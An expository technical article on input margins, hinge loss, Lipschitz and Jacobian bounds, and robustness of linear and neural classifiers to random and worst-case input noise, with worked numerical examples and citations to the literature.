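# Input margin, robustness to input noise and the hinge loss in neural classifiers

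## Margins, noise and the hinge loss

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its input margin at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. A disturbance smaller than that distance cannot change the prediction, so training for large input margins is one way to make a classifier tolerate noise. This idea is older than deep learning. The support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in its now standard form in 1995, is trained to separate classes with a line or plane that is far from the training data.

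The input margin of a linear classifier has a one-line formula. For deep networks there is no efficient way to compute it in general, so training has to use quantities that are easy to compute, namely the network's outputs and their derivatives. Most of the theory and experiments examine how well these quantities serve as proxies for the input margin.

### Scores and distances

A classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score f(x) for an input x, and the sign of the score is the decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes; if the score is continuous, f(x) = 0 there. The output margin, m = y f(x), is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. The input margin is the length of the smallest change δ that puts x + δ on the boundary.

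The linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is 1.5 + 4 − 5 = 0.5 at the input x = (0.5, 1). The input has label +1, so its output margin is also 0.5. The distance from a point to the line f = 0 is |f(x)|/‖w‖, where w = (3, 4) is the weight vector and ‖w‖ = 5. The input margin is therefore 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.44, 0.92).

Doubling the score to 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 doubles the output margin to 1. The line where the score is zero does not move, so the input margin is still 0.1. The same is true of nonlinear classifiers. Multiplying all the scores of any classifier by a positive constant multiplies every output margin by that constant but changes no decisions, so the boundary stays the same. A loss that depends only on scores therefore does not control distance in input space, because training can lower the loss by scaling up the scores without moving the boundary.

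With more than two classes, a classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score, and the same definitions apply to differences between scores. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The output margin is the score of the correct class, f_y(x), minus the largest other score. For a correctly classified input, the input margin is the distance to the nearest boundary between y and another class. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the largest other score and equals the output margin when the prediction is correct.

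Distance here is Euclidean unless the text names another norm, but much work on image classifiers uses the largest change to any single coordinate. In the example, lowering both coordinates by 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071 reaches the boundary, so the input margin in that norm is 0.071. The 7 is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4. In general, the divisor is the dual norm of the weights. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the largest-coordinate norm is the sum of absolute values.

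One can also measure a margin inside a network, as the distance from a hidden layer's representation of the input to the boundary. These distances have their own scaling problem. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) gives the example of two consecutive layers, where multiplying the first layer's weights by a constant and dividing the second's by the same constant increases distances at the first layer by that factor. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output max(0, z)), this changes neither the function from input to score nor the input margin.

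### The hinge loss and its rival

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the output margin. It is zero when m is at least 1 and rises linearly as m falls below 1, so a correct decision with a margin between 0 and 1 still incurs some loss. The hinge loss is convex in the score, which helps optimisation, and it is never smaller than the count of errors. In the example, doubling the score reduces the hinge loss from 0.5 to 0 without moving the boundary.

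The soft-margin support vector machine removes this free gain by adding a penalty on the weights. In the form that Ginodi (2011), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, gives, with the linear score w·x − b, training minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)).

A correctly classified point with output margin 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. The hinge term is therefore zero only for points that are on the correct side of the boundary and outside a band of total width 2/‖w‖ around it. The shorter the weight vector, the wider the band. The margin is called "soft" because points may lie inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary, though they then incur a loss.

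The coefficient λ sets the exchange rate. A large λ favours short weights and a wide band, and tolerates more training points inside it. With a small λ the minimiser fits the training points more closely and accepts a narrower band. For the single point of the example, doubling the weights removes 0.5 of hinge loss but raises the penalty from 12.5λ to 50λ, so it lowers the total only if λ is below 1/75. "Fit" will mean how low the loss is on the unperturbed training data, and in these terms λ trades fit against margin. (For linear classifiers, an unsquared version of the same norm penalty is equivalent to training against bounded perturbations of the data.)

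Neural networks more often use cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)) at output margin m. The loss is about 0.31 at a margin of 1, about 0.007 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches zero. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) points out that when a linear classifier separates the training data, scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero, but no finite weights attain it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on such data makes the norm of the weights grow to infinity, although only their direction affects the predictions.

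The hinge loss on the same data reaches exactly zero at finite weights, and its gradient is also zero once every output margin exceeds 1. Training with an unpenalised hinge loss therefore stops changing the classifier at that point, while training with cross-entropy continues to change it. Neither loss value alone bounds the distance from a training point to the decision boundary, because scaling up the outputs can make both losses arbitrarily small however close the boundary is to a correctly classified point.

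### Derivatives, and a guaranteed distance

Relating scores to distances requires knowing how fast the scores change as the input moves. The Jacobian gives these rates of change. It is the matrix of derivatives of a network's scores with respect to its inputs, with one row per score and one column per input coordinate. In the two-class case it is a single row, the gradient ∇f(x). This gradient is w everywhere for a linear score but varies with the input for a network.

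Near x, the score at x + δ is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. The shortest δ that makes this expression zero is parallel to the gradient and has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. The linearised margin is therefore m/‖∇f(x)‖, the output margin divided by the norm of its gradient. For many classes, Elsayed and colleagues derive the same formula with the lead f_y − fⱼ in the numerator and the dual norm of ∇f_y − ∇fⱼ, a difference of two rows of the Jacobian, in the denominator. Doubling the scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the linearised margin stays the same. Training can increase it by raising the output margin while keeping the gradient small, or by shrinking the gradient while keeping the output margin large. A Jacobian penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the norm of the Jacobian, shrinks the gradient. For a linear score, it is a penalty on the weights, as in the support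 vector machine.

The linearised margin is exact for linear scores but can be too small or too large for others. For example, the one-dimensional score f(x) = x² − 1 has boundary points −1 and 1. At x = 2 the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the estimate is 0.75, which is less than the true distance of 1. At x = 0.5 the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is again 0.75, which is more than the true distance of 0.5.

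A guarantee requires the largest rate of change instead of the local one. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L such that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, it equals the largest gradient norm on that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

The bound on the input margin follows in a few lines. Let x be a correctly classified input of class y, let j be a rival class, and write g = f_y − fⱼ for the difference of their scores, with Lipschitz constant Lⱼ. At any point x′ on the boundary between y and j, g(x′) = 0. Then

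g(x) = |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ Lⱼ‖x − x′‖, and so ‖x − x′‖ ≥ g(x)/Lⱼ.

The input margin is therefore at least the smallest value of (f_y(x) − fⱼ(x))/Lⱼ over the rival classes. With two classes, this bound is the output margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score difference. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the bound for general norms and extend it to ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere. They also explain it geometrically. The graph of g stays inside a double cone with slopes ±L through its value at x, so g cannot reach zero before the cone does.

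In the linear example L = ‖w‖ = 5 and the bound gives 0.5/5 = 0.1, the exact input margin. For curved scores it usually underestimates the input margin. A somewhat better local version divides the output margin by the largest gradient within a ball of radius R around x, and guarantees the smaller of R and this quotient. For f(x) = x² − 1 and R = 1, it gives 0.5 at x = 2 and 0.25 at x = 0.5, each half the true distance to the boundary. Both versions give only a lower bound on the input margin. As Ngnawé and colleagues observe, a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that inputs with larger output margins lie farther from the boundary than inputs with smaller ones.

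### Why the exact distance is out of reach

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region every score is linear. Finding the nearest boundary point inside one region is easy, but there can be a huge number of regions. A single hidden layer of 100 units acting on ten inputs can produce about 19 trillion, and depth multiplies the count. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for the general problem of verifying a network's outputs over a set of inputs, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method if a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical satisfiability holds.

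Robustness is hard to verify even approximately. Exact verification was already known to be NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons when distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes. An exact solver could take hours to check a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper limit that is quick to compute but typically loose.

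In practice, researchers bound the input margin from above and below. The size of any perturbation that changes the prediction is an upper bound, and a certification method gives a lower bound. On small networks where the exact margin was available, the certified bounds of Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of it and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time of the exact computation.

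### Two kinds of input noise, and wrong labels

Random noise is a perturbation that does not depend on the classifier, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each input coordinate. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the most damaging change within a size limit ε. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes between the analyses used for each. Worst-case analysis checks whether any harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, or finds the largest radius without one, which is the input margin. Random-noise analysis measures the probability that the prediction does not change under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution.

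In the linear example, the boundary is 0.1 away from x, so a worst-case step of length 0.2 crosses it. A step of the same length in a random direction crosses it only when it points within 60 degrees of the shortest route, which happens one time in three. This probability also depends on curvature, which is how strongly the decision boundary bends near an input. If the boundary were a circle of radius 0.1 around x, every step of length 0.2 would cross it, even though the input margin would be the same. The input margin therefore guarantees that no noise shorter than itself, random or not, changes the classification, but it does not determine how often longer random noise changes it.

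The hinge loss used in training can also be made robust to either random or worst-case noise. The random version is the average of max(0, 1 − y f(x + n)) over random noise n, which has a closed form when the score is linear and the noise is Gaussian. The worst-case version is the maximum of max(0, 1 − y f(x + δ)) over perturbations δ no longer than ε. At the example point, where the ordinary hinge loss is 0.5, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average to about 0.54, while a worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.1 raises the loss to 1. Adversarial training approximates the maximum by finding damaging perturbations of the training inputs, and it trains on the altered inputs. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test inputs, is the usual measure of any performance lost through such training.

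A method that uses random draws can still support a claim about worst-case perturbations rather than random noise. Zhao gives the example of randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over randomly perturbed copies of an input to certify a radius against worst-case perturbations.

Wrong labels are a different problem from input noise, because the input is intact but the training set gives it the wrong class. These errors may occur at a fixed rate, at a rate that depends on the true class, or more often for inputs that are hard to judge. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that degraded inputs are more likely to receive wrong labels, so the two problems can occur together. The hinge loss has no built-in protection against label errors. In an example from *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011), a threshold near 10.4 perfectly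 separates three points on a line. With a 30% chance of a flipped label, the threshold that minimises the expected hinge loss moves to 8, which puts one of the points on the wrong side. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on data with wrong labels and on data with Gaussian noise in the inputs, and found that the resulting input margins depended strongly on the type of corruption.

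## Exact results for linear classifiers

### The error rate under Gaussian noise

When the score is linear, the input margin and the noise level together determine how often Gaussian noise changes the decision. Write the score as f(x) = w·x + b, and let x be an input with label y, output margin m and input margin d = m/‖w‖. Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ on every coordinate changes the output margin from m to m + y w·n. The added term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The decision is wrong when this term falls below −m, which equals −d‖w‖. After division by σ‖w‖, the condition is that a standard normal variable falls below −d/σ. Hence

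error rate = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

The norm of the weights cancels because scaling the score changes no decisions. An input margin of σ gives an error rate of 15.9%, a margin of 2σ gives 2.3% and a margin of 3σ gives 0.13%. The earlier example point (0.5, 1) has an input margin of 0.1, so noise with σ = 0.1 flips its class 15.9% of the time. An input that is already misclassified has a negative d and an error rate above one half.

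The formula does not contain the input dimension D, because only the component of the noise along w matters, and its standard deviation is σ in any dimension. The length of the whole noise vector, however, grows roughly as σ√D. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, rearrange the formula as d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, shorter than that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the typical length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

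In high dimensions, almost all noisy copies of an image lie near a sphere of radius σ√D around the clean image. A linear classifier's decision boundary is a plane, and the error rate is the share of the sphere's surface beyond it. Nearly all of that surface lies close to the equator parallel to the boundary, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of it has to pass close to the centre. A linear classifier can therefore withstand long random perturbations 99% of the time and still fail under a worst-case perturbation that is a small fraction of their length.

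### The worst case at a single point

The hinge loss under a worst-case perturbation also has an exact formula. Suppose an adversary may add to x any perturbation δ of length at most ε. The hinge loss never falls when the output margin shrinks, so the adversary's best choice is the δ that makes y w·δ as negative as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this quantity is at least −ε‖w‖, and it reaches that value when δ points straight at the boundary. Hence

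max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − y f(x + δ)) = max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖).

For the example point and ε = 0.1, this gives the loss of 1 mentioned earlier. If another norm bounds δ, the dual norm of the weights replaces ‖w‖. Ginodi extends the calculation to multiple classes. Each rival class j has the term 1 − (w_y − wⱼ)·x + ε‖w_y − wⱼ‖, and the loss is the largest of these terms, or zero if they are all negative.

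The robust loss is zero when the input margin is at least ε + 1/‖w‖, so in effect the band of the support vector machine grows by ε on each side. Ginodi describes a simple training procedure based on this result. It moves every training point a distance ε towards the current boundary, fits an ordinary support vector machine to the moved points, and repeats both steps. An earlier method by Jinbo Bi and Tong Zhang instead moves the points away from the boundary, so that noisy training examples distort the fit less.

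### One budget for all the points

The support vector machine adds its norm penalty outside the hinge, where it applies whatever the margins are. The per-point formula has ε‖w‖ inside the hinge, where it has no effect on points far from the boundary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the set of perturbations that produces the outside penalty exactly. Their adversary has a single budget c for the whole training set, and the lengths of all the perturbations together may not exceed it. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

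max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖.

The proof treats the two directions of the inequality separately. The first, that the left side is never larger than the right, holds for any data. Let aᵢ be the length of the perturbation at point i. By the formula for a single point, the loss there is at most max(0, 1 − mᵢ + aᵢ‖w‖), which is at most max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + aᵢ‖w‖. The lengths add up to at most c, so the total loss increases by at most c‖w‖.

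The other half requires the data to be non-separable, so that for every w and b at least one point lies on the boundary or on its wrong side. The hinge loss at that point is positive, so each unit the point moves in the wrong direction raises the loss by ‖w‖. If the adversary uses the entire budget c on that point, the total loss rises by exactly c‖w‖. The two sides are therefore equal for every classifier, so the same classifiers minimise both.

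An adversary who can move only one point, by at most c, can do as much damage as one who can divide the same total movement among several points. The theorem covers both cases and those in between. It also holds for the squared penalty of the standard support vector machine, with a different coefficient, because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex.

The equality can fail on separable data. With one negative point at −2 and one positive point at 2 on a line, and c = 0.5, minimising the penalised loss gives w = 0.5 and b = 0, so the boundary is midway between the points. But the worst-case loss is exactly zero for any boundary strictly between −1.5 and 1.5 if the weight is large enough, because the budget is then too small to bring either point's output margin below 1. Training against the shared-budget adversary could therefore produce any of these boundaries, whereas the penalty selects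 the one with the widest margin. As Xu and colleagues note, the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss here.

Later work removed this condition by letting the adversary move probability instead of whole points. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) considers every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. (At its simplest, this distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.) The worst expected hinge loss over this set is the average training loss plus ρ times the dual norm of the weights. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) approaches the worst case in linear regression by moving a small fraction γ of one training point's probability a distance proportional to 1/γ, which keeps the average distance the same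 as γ shrinks. The construction also works for the hinge loss, because the initial stretch over which the loss stays at zero becomes negligible if the probability travels far enough. Separability therefore no longer matters. However, the perturbations in this worst case are unlimited in length, unlike small input noise. The equivalence also assumes that the adversary never changes a label.

These results depend on a match between the loss and the set of allowed perturbations. For linear regression, *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) shows that training against worst-case perturbations is not generally equivalent to adding a penalty, and characterises when the two are equivalent.

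### A separate budget for each point

If every point has its own budget ε, the adversary can attack all of them at once and the training loss becomes

Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖).

A point with an output margin of at most 1 adds the full ε‖w‖ to the loss, and a point with an output margin above 1 + ε‖w‖ adds nothing. For N training points, the total increase is between 0 and Nε‖w‖, depending on where the boundary runs. If some boundary has all the points on the correct side and farther than ε away, large enough weights bring the loss, including this increase, to zero, and wider margins can't reduce it further.

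Giving each of the N training points its own perturbation budget, instead of one budget shared by all of them, can make training much more conservative. To include every perturbation that a shared budget c allows, each point needs its own budget of c, and the coefficient of ‖w‖ can then be as large as Nc. With 1,000 training points, the penalty can be up to 1,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why classifiers with an ordinary norm penalty often did better than classifiers trained with separate budgets when the noise was neutral rather than adversarial. Separate budgets are still the right model for an attacker who can alter every input at test time, and adversarial training uses them.

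The two kinds of budget also differ in how easy they are to set. Ginodi objects that the coefficient in the theorem is hard to set from knowledge of the noise because it refers to the whole data set, whereas one can estimate the noise level of a single measurement from its sensor. Xu and colleagues propose choosing c so that the total length of the random noise stays below it with a high probability, such as 99%. The penalised loss then bounds the loss on the noisy data with at least that probability.

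This bound is valid but very loose in high dimensions. Gaussian noise on 3,072 coordinates has a length of about 55σ, so the penalty is about 55σ‖w‖ per point. But the noise raises the expected hinge loss of a point by at most 0.4σ‖w‖, because nearly all of it lies in directions that do not affect the score. A norm penalty scaled to the length of random noise therefore guards against perturbations far more harmful than random noise.

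Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why norm penalties help on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, nearly every test point can be paired with its own training point of the same class within a small fixed distance c, and the theorem bounds the loss on those pairs. The expected error on new data is then at most the average hinge loss plus c‖w‖, plus a term that goes to zero as the sample grows.

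### The widest margin and the lowest noise error

Since Φ(−d/σ) falls as d grows, at every noise level the boundary that maximizes the smallest margin also minimizes the highest noise error among the training points. It does not necessarily minimize the noise error averaged over those points.

Take nine negative points at −1 and one positive point at +1 on a line, with a classifier that predicts the positive class above a threshold t. The widest margin is at t = 0, where every point is at distance 1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, each point has a noise error of Φ(−2), or 2.3%. For a general threshold, the mean noise error is

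0.9 Φ(−(1 + t)/σ) + 0.1 Φ(−(1 − t)/σ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = (σ²/2) ln 9, which is about 0.275 here. The error falls to 0.5% at each negative point and rises to 7.3% at the positive one. The mean error drops from 2.3% to 1.2%, even though the smallest margin shrinks from 1 to 0.73.

| σ | Best threshold | Mean noise error at threshold 0 | Mean noise error at best threshold | Smallest input margin at best threshold |
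|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.0032% | 0.0018% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 15.9% | 7.0% | −0.10 |

At σ = 1, the threshold that does best under noise is beyond the positive point, so it misclassifies one of the ten clean training points. The maximum-margin classifier gets all ten right.

As σ shrinks to 0, the best threshold returns to 0 and the two solutions converge, because Φ falls so steeply in its tail. At σ = 0.1, a point with margin 0.9 has a noise error about 15,000 times that of a point with margin 1, so the smallest margin dominates the average unless the other points are enormously more numerous. The better boundary keeps its relative advantage even as the two converge. In this example, its mean error tends to 60% of the error at t = 0, though both errors are negligible by then.

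The imbalance between the classes causes the whole shift. If the two classes have equal weight in the average, t = 0 is best at every σ. Whether the maximum-margin boundary is a good choice thus depends on the goal. It limits the effect of noise on the most exposed point, which may belong to a rare class, but another boundary can do better on average over all the points while doing worse on that one.

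### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Real noise is rarely equal in all directions. One sensor may be less accurate than another, or errors in neighbouring pixels may be correlated. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. The noise in the score, w·n, then has variance wᵀΣw, and the error rate becomes

Φ(−d‖w‖ / √(wᵀΣw)).

The quantity to compare with √(wᵀΣw) is d‖w‖, which is simply the output margin. When Σ = σ²I, the formula reduces to Φ(−d/σ).

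When the noise differs between coordinates, a boundary with a smaller input margin can have a much lower error rate. Suppose there is a positive point at (1, 0.5) and a negative point at (−1, −0.5), with noise of standard deviation 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the points and has a margin of 1.12 and a noise error of 10.6%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate has a margin of just 0.5, but this is five standard deviations of the noise on that coordinate, so the classifier makes an error only about once in 3.5 million draws.

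Dividing each coordinate by its own noise level would have avoided the mistake here, because the margin would then be measured in standard deviations of noise. In the matching version of the theorem on shared budgets, the adversary's allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights along the ellipsoid's long axes. Rescaling features to similar variance, a common step before training, often improves results, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary norm penalty corresponds to spherical noise.

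Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, build unequal noise into the training loss. They ask that the hinge loss of each uncertain point stay below some value with a chosen probability κ, and minimise the sum of these values together with the usual norm penalty. For Gaussian noise the smallest such value is

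max(0, 1 − m + γ√(wᵀΣw)), with γ = Φ⁻¹(κ).

This is the same expression as the worst-case hinge for a perturbation anywhere in an ellipsoid of radius γ standard deviations. When the noise is equal in all directions, it is the per-point hinge with ε = γσ. For a linear score, a requirement on random noise at 99% probability is therefore the same as a requirement on worst-case perturbations of length 2.33σ. If only the mean and covariance of the noise are known, and not the shape of its distribution, γ must be √(κ/(1 − κ)), which at 99% is 9.95, more than four times the 2.33 above.

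The benefit of noise being random rather than worst-case also depends on how the weights are spread across the coordinates. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the amount of random noise a linear classifier tolerates with its input margin. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ and fixed total variance, the ratio is of the order of ‖w‖₂/√(wᵀΣw), where w is the weight vector. This is √D in D dimensions if the noise has equal variance in every direction. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, with the margin measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the ratio is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Randomness therefore makes no difference in order of magnitude if the classifier uses a single coordinate, but it increases the tolerated noise by a factor of order √D if the weight vector points in a random direction.

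### Noise on the output

All of this noise enters before the weights are applied. A biological neuron also has noise that enters afterwards, such as fluctuations in its firing threshold, and a large input margin alone does not protect against it. Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity*, model a neuron as a perceptron, a linear classifier that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. They define its input robustness as the smallest input margin over a set of patterns, and its output robustness as the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over the same patterns. The output robustness equals the input robustness multiplied by ‖w‖.

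In the model, the threshold is fixed, the norm of the weights has an upper limit, inputs cannot be negative and each connection is permanently either excitatory or inhibitory. The classifier therefore cannot make output noise negligible by scaling up its weights and threshold together. Under these constraints, the weights that maximise the input margin are often very small. With D inputs, each weight is of order 1/D and their norm is of order 1/√D, so the weighted sum stays within about 1/√D of the threshold. Output noise of ordinary size then overwhelms the signal.

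By contrast, weights that maximise output robustness are each of order 1/√D, and the total excitation and total inhibition are both far larger than the threshold but nearly cancel. The input margin of this balanced solution is close to the maximum, so maximising robustness to output noise only slightly reduces robustness to input noise. The main drawback is lower capacity, because balanced solutions exist only for a smaller number of patterns when the share of excitatory inputs is above a critical value.

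Rubin and colleagues tested weights that maximize input margin and weights that maximize output robustness in simulated memory networks, where each neuron's output is an input to the others. Networks with the largest input margins recovered a stored memory from a somewhat more corrupted starting state. Networks with the largest output robustness kept their memories stable under about ten times as much output noise. The result depends on the neuron's fixed threshold, so it does not apply to every perceptron, but it shows that a claim of robustness to noise needs to specify where the noise enters.

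### Why curved boundaries escape the proofs

These proofs all rely on the fact that a perturbation changes a linear score only through the perturbation's component along w, and by the same amount at every input. The formulas therefore hold in any dimension and for any weights, however they were chosen. They do not imply that training will find a large margin, or that a boundary that is not flat will behave the same way.

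For the same input margin, a curved boundary can give a much higher or lower noise error rate than a flat one. In 3,072 dimensions, with σ = 0.1 and an input margin of 0.23, a flat boundary gives an error rate of 1%. A boundary that surrounds the input at that distance, like the circle in the earlier example, raises the rate to nearly 100%. If the wrong class occupies only a tiny ball 0.23 away, the noisy input almost never lands there, and the error rate is close to zero.

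One result holds for error regions of any shape, but it concerns distances from noisy inputs, not from the clean one. Ford and colleagues derive it from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about how compact a region of given probability can be. If Gaussian noise around an input causes errors with probability μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary attains this bound. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error.

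Recovering the result for the clean input requires assuming that the boundary is nearly flat. Franceschi and colleagues assume that, near the boundary point closest to the input, the boundary lies between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the input, where the small number γ measures the departure from flatness. If this holds throughout a ball large enough to contain the noise, the linear bounds still hold, with a correction that depends on γ. Whether trained networks meet this condition has to be tested empirically. The image classifiers that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the linear relation.

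The theorem on shared budgets has a similar limitation for kernel machines, which apply a linear classifier to transformed features of the input. Their boundaries are flat in feature space but usually curved in input space. Xu and colleagues prove the equivalence again for perturbations of the features. With a Gaussian kernel of width s, moving an input by a distance r moves its features by at most r/s, so the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the damage from input perturbations. The two are not equal, because most displacements in feature space correspond to no possible input and because a Gaussian kernel always makes the training data separable in feature space.

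In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) address the case this leaves open, perturbations of the input itself. Because the score is no longer linear in the input, finding the worst perturbation is in general a non-convex problem, and so is training against it. They replace the training problem with an approximation that is convex for two classes. In their experiments, even kernel machines that were not trained against perturbations withstood attacks better than neural networks with standard training. They leave a theoretical explanation in terms of margins to future work.

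For any differentiable score f, replacing w with the gradient at x turns ε‖w‖ into ε‖∇f(x)‖. This formula is accurate only if the gradient changes little over the length of the perturbation.

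## From a hinge loss under noise to a penalty on the Jacobian

A network's score is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the exact formulas for linear classifiers have approximate versions for networks, with the gradient of the output margin in place of the weights. Simplifying these formulas once more gives a Jacobian penalty, but this last step changes which training points the penalty applies to.

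### The average hinge loss for a linear score

As in the error-rate formula, Gaussian noise changes the output margin of a linear score by a normal variable with standard deviation s = σ‖w‖. The hinge loss at the noisy input is then max(0, 1 − m − sz), where z is a standard normal variable. This is positive only when z is below (1 − m)/s, so the average loss is the integral of (1 − m − sz)φ(z) over those values of z, where φ is the standard normal density. The constant 1 − m contributes (1 − m)Φ((1 − m)/s). The term −sz contributes sφ((1 − m)/s), because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z). In this way Ginodi, whose thesis Amir Globerson supervised, arrives at

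average hinge loss = (1 − m) Φ((1 − m)/s) + s φ((1 − m)/s).

The result is a smoothed hinge that is convex in the weights, lies above the ordinary hinge loss and approaches it as σ shrinks to 0. The gap is largest at the hinge's kink, m = 1, where it equals s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The norm ‖w‖ enters the loss through s, not as a separate penalty. Since σ and ‖w‖ occur only as a product, doubling σ raises the loss as much as doubling ‖w‖ at the same output margin.

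In Ginodi's set-up, an adversary chooses the noise covariance, subject to a limit of σ² on the total variance. The most damaging choice puts all the variance along w. Noise with variance σ² in each of D directions has D times the total variance but produces the same loss, because the D − 1 directions orthogonal to w do not affect the score.

### Replacing the weights with a gradient

For a network, a first-order expansion of the output margin around the input x gives

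m(x + n) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·n.

In the two-class case ∇m is y∇f, which has the same norm as ∇f. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) notes that the Jacobian governs the stability of a prediction when the perturbation is small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. The noise then enters only through its product with ∇m(x), just as it entered a linear score through its product with w, so Ginodi's formula still applies with s = σ‖∇m(x)‖. However, s now differs from input to input, and the loss is no longer convex in the network's weights, because both m and ∇m depend on them in a complicated way.

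The worst-case formula carries over in the same way, with the most damaging perturbation now pointing straight down the gradient:

worst-case hinge loss ≈ max(0, 1 − m + ε‖∇m‖).

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) derives the best perturbation under other limits. If the limit applies to the largest change in any coordinate, the best perturbation changes every coordinate by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. If the limit applies to the sum of absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative in absolute value. In each case the dual norm of the gradient replaces ‖∇m‖.

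Expanding the margin rather than the loss matters for the hinge. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, expand the loss and find that a worst-case perturbation raises it by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. That works well for cross-entropy, but the gradient of the hinge loss is zero wherever m is above 1. At a point with m = 1.1, a margin gradient of norm 2 and ε = 0.1, expanding the loss predicts no damage, although the perturbation lowers the margin to 0.9 and so causes a loss of 0.1. Shaham and colleagues find perturbations by taking a single uphill step on the loss. If the loss is a hinge, the zero gradient at such a point gives that step no direction.

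### Moving the gradient outside the hinge

In both formulas the gradient norm sits inside the loss. A Jacobian penalty puts it outside, as a separate term:

max(0, 1 − m) + λ‖∇m‖.

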